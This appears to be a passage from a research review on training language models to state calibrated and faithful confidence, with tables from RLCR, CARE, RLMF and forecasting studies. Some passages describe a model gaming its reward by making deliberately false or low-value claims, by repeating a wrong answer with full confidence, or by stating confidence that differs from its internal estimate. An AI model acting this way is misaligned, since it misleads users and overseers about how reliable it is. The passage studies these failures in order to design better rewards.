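The obvious claim now gets almost no reward, and the informative ones get the most. But the deliberately false claim is also rewarded, because the model assigns it a low probability and the baseline doesn't. Using the combined reward for both forecasts doesn't help, since both then get the same point for correctness and the points cancel. Subtracting one point for each wrong claim, as in the last column, removes the incentive to lie, but then the model gains no reward by including the year of birth, even with an honest confidence of 50%.

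No published experiment appears to have tested this reward on long text. A trained model could also learn to make claims on which the baseline is inaccurate, whether or not anyone cares about them.

### Scoring the reader's forecast

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, applied the scoring rule to the reader's probabilities instead of the writer's. They turned a TriviaQA question into an open-ended request, such as to write a paragraph about the question's topic. The model writes the paragraph, including how sure it is of various claims. A reader, which in training is another language model, uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to the original question. The reward is the log of the probability the reader gave to the right answer.

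The model can't choose the question, so it gains nothing from an easy claim that doesn't help the reader. Suppose the question is when the engineer was born, and the model is certain of the 1930s and 50% sure of 1931. If it writes only "in the 1930s", the reader spreads the probability evenly over ten years and the log score is −2.30. Adding that 1931 has a 50% chance raises the average score to −1.79. A paragraph without any date would score lower than either.

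Band and colleagues wanted text that leads to good decisions. Tracking real users' decisions would have been impractical, so they scored forecasts instead, relying on earlier results showing that calibrated forecasts support good decisions. They trained Llama 2 7B with PPO and compared it with versions trained for factuality on the same data. Readers of the PPO model's paragraphs, both language models and people, were much better calibrated and at least as accurate. The improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions.

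The model may have preferred vague claims when writing biographies, which were not part of its training. Even before reinforcement learning, the version that had learned to express confidence made more accurate claims than the model trained by reinforcement learning for factuality. Band and colleagues found this surprising and attribute it to a higher proportion of less "precise" claims. The supervised stage must have caused it, since the reader's reward came later. They don't report how specific the claims were at each stage, so it is unclear whether that reward made them more or less vague.

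The method also depends on which questions the trainer asks. A reward based on trivia questions encourages the model to state facts that appear in trivia. Band and colleagues suggest building a set of questions closer to real decisions.

### Experts who influence what gets scored

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem with human experts. Suppose a doctor gives whichever of two treatments an expert rates more likely to work, and pays the expert by the Brier score of the forecast for that treatment. Treatment A works 60% of the time and treatment B 10%. Honest forecasts lead the doctor to choose A, and the expert's average penalty is 0.24. If the expert forecasts 5% for A and 10% for B, the doctor chooses B and the average penalty falls to 0.09. Nobody tests the false forecast for A, just as nobody scores the claims a model leaves out of a biography.

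*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) reviews this work. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a decision-maker who relies on one expert's forecasts can't always be sure of taking the best action. Later papers found partial solutions for a single expert, and Hudson showed in 2025 that competition between two experts can solve the problem. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) constructs scoring rules that keep forecasts honest when experts also care which decision the decision-maker makes.

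The outcomes in these models are still given, whereas Hudson and colleagues let the expert choose them, which is closer to the biography. In their example, a company can keep its old software or deploy an update, and the result may exceed the target, meet it, or be a minor or major failure. These results are worth 10, 9, 5 and 0 to the company, respectively. If the expert reports all four probabilities, the old software has an expected value of 7.60 and the update 7.45. If the expert reports only the total chance of failure, and the company assumes minor and major failures are equally likely, the values become 7.10 and 7.83, so the company deploys the update. Every number the expert gave was honest, but the company couldn't tell from the combined category that most of the update's failures are major.

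Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably get a single expert to choose the simplest categories that still lead to the right decision. If the vaguest report scores highest, the expert will give it even when it leaves out something important. Otherwise, the expert will give a more detailed report even when the vaguest one is enough.

Two experts can be paid in a way that gives the first a reason to leave out only details that wouldn't change the decision. The first expert proposes a set of categories, and the second may split them further. Each expert's payment depends on how simple the categories are, but if the split changes the decision, the first pays the second a large sum. One model can play both roles. Hudson and colleagues demonstrate the method by having language models pick a few tests that help a weaker model judge computer code.

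This approach requires a known decision that the text is meant to inform, and most readers of a biography have none in mind. It suits narrower uses better, such as a medical summary written to help a doctor choose between two treatments. In that case, a second model could earn a reward for adding an omitted fact that changes the doctor's choice.

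## Does calibrated confidence show what the model itself believes?

Suppose a language model gives the same answer to a question in all 20 samples, but answers of this kind are right only 30% of the time. The Brier penalty is lowest on average when the model reports a confidence of 0.3. If we take the unanimous answers as a sign of what the model believes, it would have to report a confidence of 1 to express that belief.

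"Honest confidence" can therefore mean faithfulness as well as calibration and discrimination, the two standards used so far. Stated confidence is faithful when it matches the model's own uncertainty, which researchers estimate from how much the model's answers vary or from its internal states.

### Splitting the Brier score

Always reporting the average accuracy gives an ECE of 0 but no discrimination, as the first section showed. The Brier score penalises both kinds of failure. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a standard way to separate its parts, which goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973:

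Brier penalty = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute the terms, we first find the accuracy of the answers at each level of reported confidence. Reliability is the average squared gap between the confidence and that accuracy, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy.

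The table applies this to the 100 questions from the first section. The model gets 50 of them right 90% of the time and the other 50 right 30% of the time.

| Reports on easy and hard questions | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier penalty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.175 | 0.81 |
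| 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

The overconfident reports of 1.0 and 0.5 get a lower penalty than the perfectly calibrated 0.6 because they separate the two kinds of question. The last row has the same resolution although its order is backwards, because resolution counts separation in either direction. The backwards order results in poor reliability instead.

We can use the same split to estimate where RLCR's gain on HotpotQA came from. Damani and colleagues report a Brier penalty of 0.37 after training for correctness alone and 0.21 after training with the combined reward. Accuracy was about the same in both runs, so the uncertainty term was about 0.235 in each. The correctness-only model reported confidence of 0.9 or more on nearly every question, which gives a reliability term of about 0.37², or 0.14, and almost no resolution. RLCR's reliability term was close to zero,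 which leaves a resolution of about 0.025. So roughly 0.14 of the improvement came from better calibration and about 0.02 from better discrimination. A model whose confidence perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones would have a resolution of 0.235.

### RLCR on unfamiliar questions

RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA is also modest compared with that of a signal that needs no confidence training. Damani and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.72 for the average probability that the correctness-only model gave to the tokens of its answer. This signal ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's reported confidence, but it was far too high as a probability of being correct, with an ECE of 0.36.

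They also tested both models on datasets unlike the training data. The table shows averages over six such datasets for the models trained on HotpotQA and five for those trained on mathematics.

| Training data | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | combined | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
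| Mathematics | combined | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The untrained model had an ECE of 0.40 on the first group of datasets. Training for correctness made calibration worse than that, while RLCR roughly halved the error to 0.21, which is still seven times RLCR's error on HotpotQA. The scoring rule rewards accurate confidence on the training questions, and its guarantee doesn't extend to other kinds of questions.

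### Rewarding the order of the answers

A user who only wants to know which answers to accept needs good discrimination more than exact probabilities. CARE, the method by Rodriguez and Rohrbach that encourages varied reports, trains for this by comparing answers to different questions. It pools 384 answers to 12 mathematics questions and sorts them by confidence. For each of seven tolerated error rates from 0 to 25%, it then finds the lowest cut-off at which the answers above it stay within that rate. Right answers gain reward above the cut-off and lose it below, and wrong answers do the opposite. The amount is the squared distance from the cut-off, so with a cut-off of 0.5, a right answer gains 0.04 at a confidence of 0.7 and loses 0.04 at 0.3.

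This reward is not a proper scoring rule. For a fixed cut-off and an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is 2p − 1 times a quantity that rises with confidence, so the model maximizes it by reporting 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below. CARE's bonuses for variety probably keep the reports away from these extremes, and its full version also includes a small Brier reward.

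Rodriguez and Rohrbach removed parts of the reward to see which mattered. In the table, coverage is the share of mathematics answers a user could accept without exceeding the given error rate. AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged as the user goes from accepting only the most confident answer to accepting all of them. Lower values are better.

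| Training | Coverage at 1% error | Coverage at 5% error | AURC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CARE | 18.2% | 42.4% | 12.5% | 73.1% |
| CARE without the Brier reward | 3.0% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 73.9% |
| CARE without the cut-off rewards | 0.6% | 16.3% | 19.3% | 72.4% |
| RLCR | 0.0% | 0.8% | 19.3% | 73.1% |

Dropping the Brier reward did little harm overall. Coverage at 1% error fell sharply, but that figure can depend on just a few confident mistakes. On other subjects, dropping it improved both AURC and accuracy. Dropping the cut-off rewards did much more damage, even though training still included the Brier reward and the bonuses for variety.

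AURC gives mistakes among the most confident answers more weight than AUROC does. Suppose four answers are ranked from most to least confident. If the first and last are right, the AUROC is 0.5 and the AURC is 41.7%. If the middle two are right instead, the AUROC is still 0.5, but the AURC rises to 58.3% because the most confident answer is wrong.

The drawback of CARE's approach is that a report of 0.7 need not mean a 70% chance of being right. Rodriguez and Rohrbach therefore use 1,000 labelled training examples to fit a curve that rescales the reports without changing their order. After this step, CARE had a higher ECE than RLCR on mathematics (0.125 versus 0.087) but a lower Brier penalty (0.148 versus 0.166), because its better discrimination outweighed its worse calibration.

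### High confidence in contradictory answers

Neither calibration nor discrimination requires a model's confidence reports on one question to be consistent with each other. In one of two checks of this consistency for RLCR, Damani and colleagues fixed an answer and had the model analyse its uncertainty several times. The stated confidence usually varied little.

Second, they sampled several answers to each question, averaged the confidence given to each distinct answer and added the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should be at most 1. A model that answers "Lyon" with confidence 0.8 in one sample and "Paris" with 0.7 in another has a total of 1.5, so at least one of the two numbers is too high.

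On HotpotQA, RLCR's confidence totals clustered tightly around 1. On unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 1, though by less than the correctness-only model's did. Damani and colleagues conclude that a model may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers after RLCR. The Brier penalty scores each response separately, so it penalises the error in each confidence number but not contradictions between responses.

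The test can also miss serious overconfidence. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time with confidence 1 has a total of 1 and passes. Even on HotpotQA, a total of 1 is too high when every sampled answer is wrong, which is likely for some of the questions that lack the necessary paragraphs.

### How to measure the model's own uncertainty

To judge whether a model's stated confidence is faithful, researchers need an independent estimate of its uncertainty. One option is to sample many answers to the same question and measure how often they agree. But agreement depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. At a temperature of zero, every sample is the same, so the model looks certain about everything.

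Token probabilities don't require repeated sampling, but they have their own bias. Damani and colleagues explain that a model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the words of that answer have high probability when the model writes them, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

The measures also disagree. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared them on multiple-choice questions in several languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between samples, confidence expressed in words and, last, confidence stated as a number. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the internal measures better at discrimination but worse at calibration. It improved the calibration of stated confidence. A model's "own uncertainty" therefore depends on the measure, and training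 can change it.

Another approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites earlier work on small instruction-tuned models whose stated confidence was almost always near the maximum. Probes separated these models' right answers from their wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, while stated confidence did little better than chance. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes could predict both the accuracy and the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-7B, but from nearly unrelated directions in its activations. This suggests that the model's stated confidence wasn't simply based on its internal signal of accuracy. Neither result comes from a model trained with a proper scoring rule.

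*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model trained as a forecaster. When it stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. A probe of its activations had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for its stated confidence. The paper concludes that the model's internal confidence is well calibrated, but that the model distorts this confidence when putting it into words.

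That conclusion may be too strong. The probe was trained on labelled outcomes, and its AUROC was almost the same as that of the stated confidence (0.756 versus 0.758), so rescaling the stated numbers with the same labels might have calibrated them about as well. The probe did remain better calibrated on questions from two new sources, which is somewhat stronger evidence. Still, a probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness, not that the model uses it as a belief.

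A model's choices are another kind of evidence about what it believes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) isolated the part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain. It found that this part predicts whether the model will later decline to answer better than it predicts whether an answer is right. Stated confidence can therefore help predict how a model will act and still be a poor guide to whether it is right.

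### Training for faithful confidence

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* rewards faithfulness directly. Its method, RLMF, has the model state its confidence after each sentence. To estimate the model's own confidence in a sentence, RLMF samples 32 responses to the question and has another model judge how consistently they support the sentence. The reward depends on how well the stated confidence matches this estimate, and also on correctness, factual calibration and the right format.

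RLMF also asks the model to predict what share of its stated confidences will be within 0.10 of the estimates. If a response has above-average faithfulness, an accurate prediction can double the part of its advantage that comes from faithfulness. The researchers think a model that can judge its own performance is better able to improve it.

They trained on 2,000 factual questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets. The faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1. The last column gives the Brier penalty for the estimated confidence, not the confidence the model states.

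| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier penalty of estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | same rewards, no self-prediction | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | same rewards, no self-prediction | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

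The gains in faithfulness are large. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 when they expressed their uncertainty in words, even with a prompt designed to make them do so faithfully. Only the reinforcement learning was limited to a single dataset, although the researchers stress that RLMF generalises from one. They had already fine-tuned each model on examples from all ten test datasets, with the estimated confidence as the label.

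The researchers describe the tradeoff between faithful and factual calibration as inherent. In the example of the 20 identical answers, no single number can match both the model's unanimity and its 30% accuracy. Reporting 1 gives an average Brier penalty of 0.70, compared with 0.21 for reporting 0.3. The conflict disappears only if the model's agreement with itself becomes a good guide to its accuracy, and training can change how good a guide it is by changing the answers. In the table, adding self-prediction improved both measures for Qwen, but it made Llama more faithful and its estimated confidence less accurate.

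A model rewarded only for faithfulness could also earn full reward by giving the same answer every time with confidence 1, however often it is wrong. This is why the rewards for correctness and factual calibration matter.

A low Brier penalty can hide low accuracy here too. When the researchers chose Qwen's training questions at random, the penalty was 0.18, slightly lower than with their own selection method, but accuracy was only 23%. At that accuracy, always reporting 0.23 confidence would also give a penalty of about 0.18, so the low penalty came mostly from the uncertainty term.

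### Better information or better reporting?

A forecaster's score can also improve because it finds better information, even if its reporting gets worse. Ye and colleagues formalize this for AlphaBet, their system that searches a news archive before it forecasts. They compare three probabilities for each event: the best forecast given everything in the archive, the best forecast given only what the model has read, and the forecast it reports. In Proposition 1, they split the avoidable part of the expected loss into an information gap between the first two and a reporting gap between the last two. With the Brier score, each gap is the average squared difference between the two probabilities.

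The gaps can move in opposite directions. Suppose the archive supports a probability of 0.8 for half of the events and 0.4 for the other half. A model that hasn't read the relevant articles can't tell which half an event belongs to, so its best forecast is 0.6 for every event, but it reports 0.7. After training, it finds the articles but exaggerates what they imply, reporting 0.95 for the first half and 0.25 for the second.

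| | Information gap | Reporting gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| After training | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

The score improves even though the reports have moved further from what the model's evidence supports. Ye and colleagues note that their proposition guarantees only that the total gets smaller, not that each part improves.

They then measured the two parts separately. They saved the articles the model found before and after training, and gave each collection to several models that could read but not search. Comparing one reader's results across the two collections shows the value of better searching, and comparing different readers on the same collection shows the value of better reading and reporting. The table gives the Brier penalty, which here ranges from 0 to 2.

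| Reader | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air after training | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Better articles reduced the penalty by 0.011 to 0.016 for every reader, including the two that had no part in the training. Replacing the untrained GLM reader with the trained one reduced it by 0.058 to 0.060. Most of the improvement therefore came from what the model did with the evidence. Some of that improvement didn't depend on reading, since the trained model was better by 0.035 even without articles.

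This improvement in reporting is not evidence of greater faithfulness, because the reporting gap compares the forecast with the best possible conclusion from the evidence, not with the model's own conclusion. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.6. A model that concludes 0.8 and reports 0.8 has the same reporting gap as one that concludes 0.6 but reports 0.8. The scoring rule penalises them equally, although the first model's error is in its reasoning and the second's is in its reporting.

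### Which kind of honesty can a scoring rule support?

If the grader is accurate and training succeeds, a proper scoring rule helps calibrate the model's confidence. It helps that confidence separate correct answers from incorrect ones only as far as the model can recognise its own mistakes. Checking either property requires trustworthy grades on new questions and reporting AUROC or coverage as well as ECE.

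The reward doesn't depend on any belief behind the stated confidence, so a good score can't establish that the confidence reflects one. One objection is that no separate belief is needed. Suppose a model gives the same answer in all 20 samples but states a confidence of 0.3. If it has learned that answers like this one are usually wrong, then 0.3 arguably is its belief, and the unanimous samples show only which answer it rates most likely. This view fits scoring rules well, because they treat a forecaster's probability as a guide to which bets it should accept.

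The objection is more convincing if the model also acts on the 0.3. We could test this on questions where a model trained with a scoring rule gives the same answer every time but reports low confidence. The model would choose between answering and asking for help, with different penalties for a wrong answer. If it asks for help whenever a 30% chance of success makes answering the worse choice on average, the number reflects an estimate the model uses. If it answers as though it were certain, it has learned to write an accurate number without relying on it. We could then alter the activations that a probe uses to estimate the model's chance of success, and check whether the stated confidence and the choice change together.
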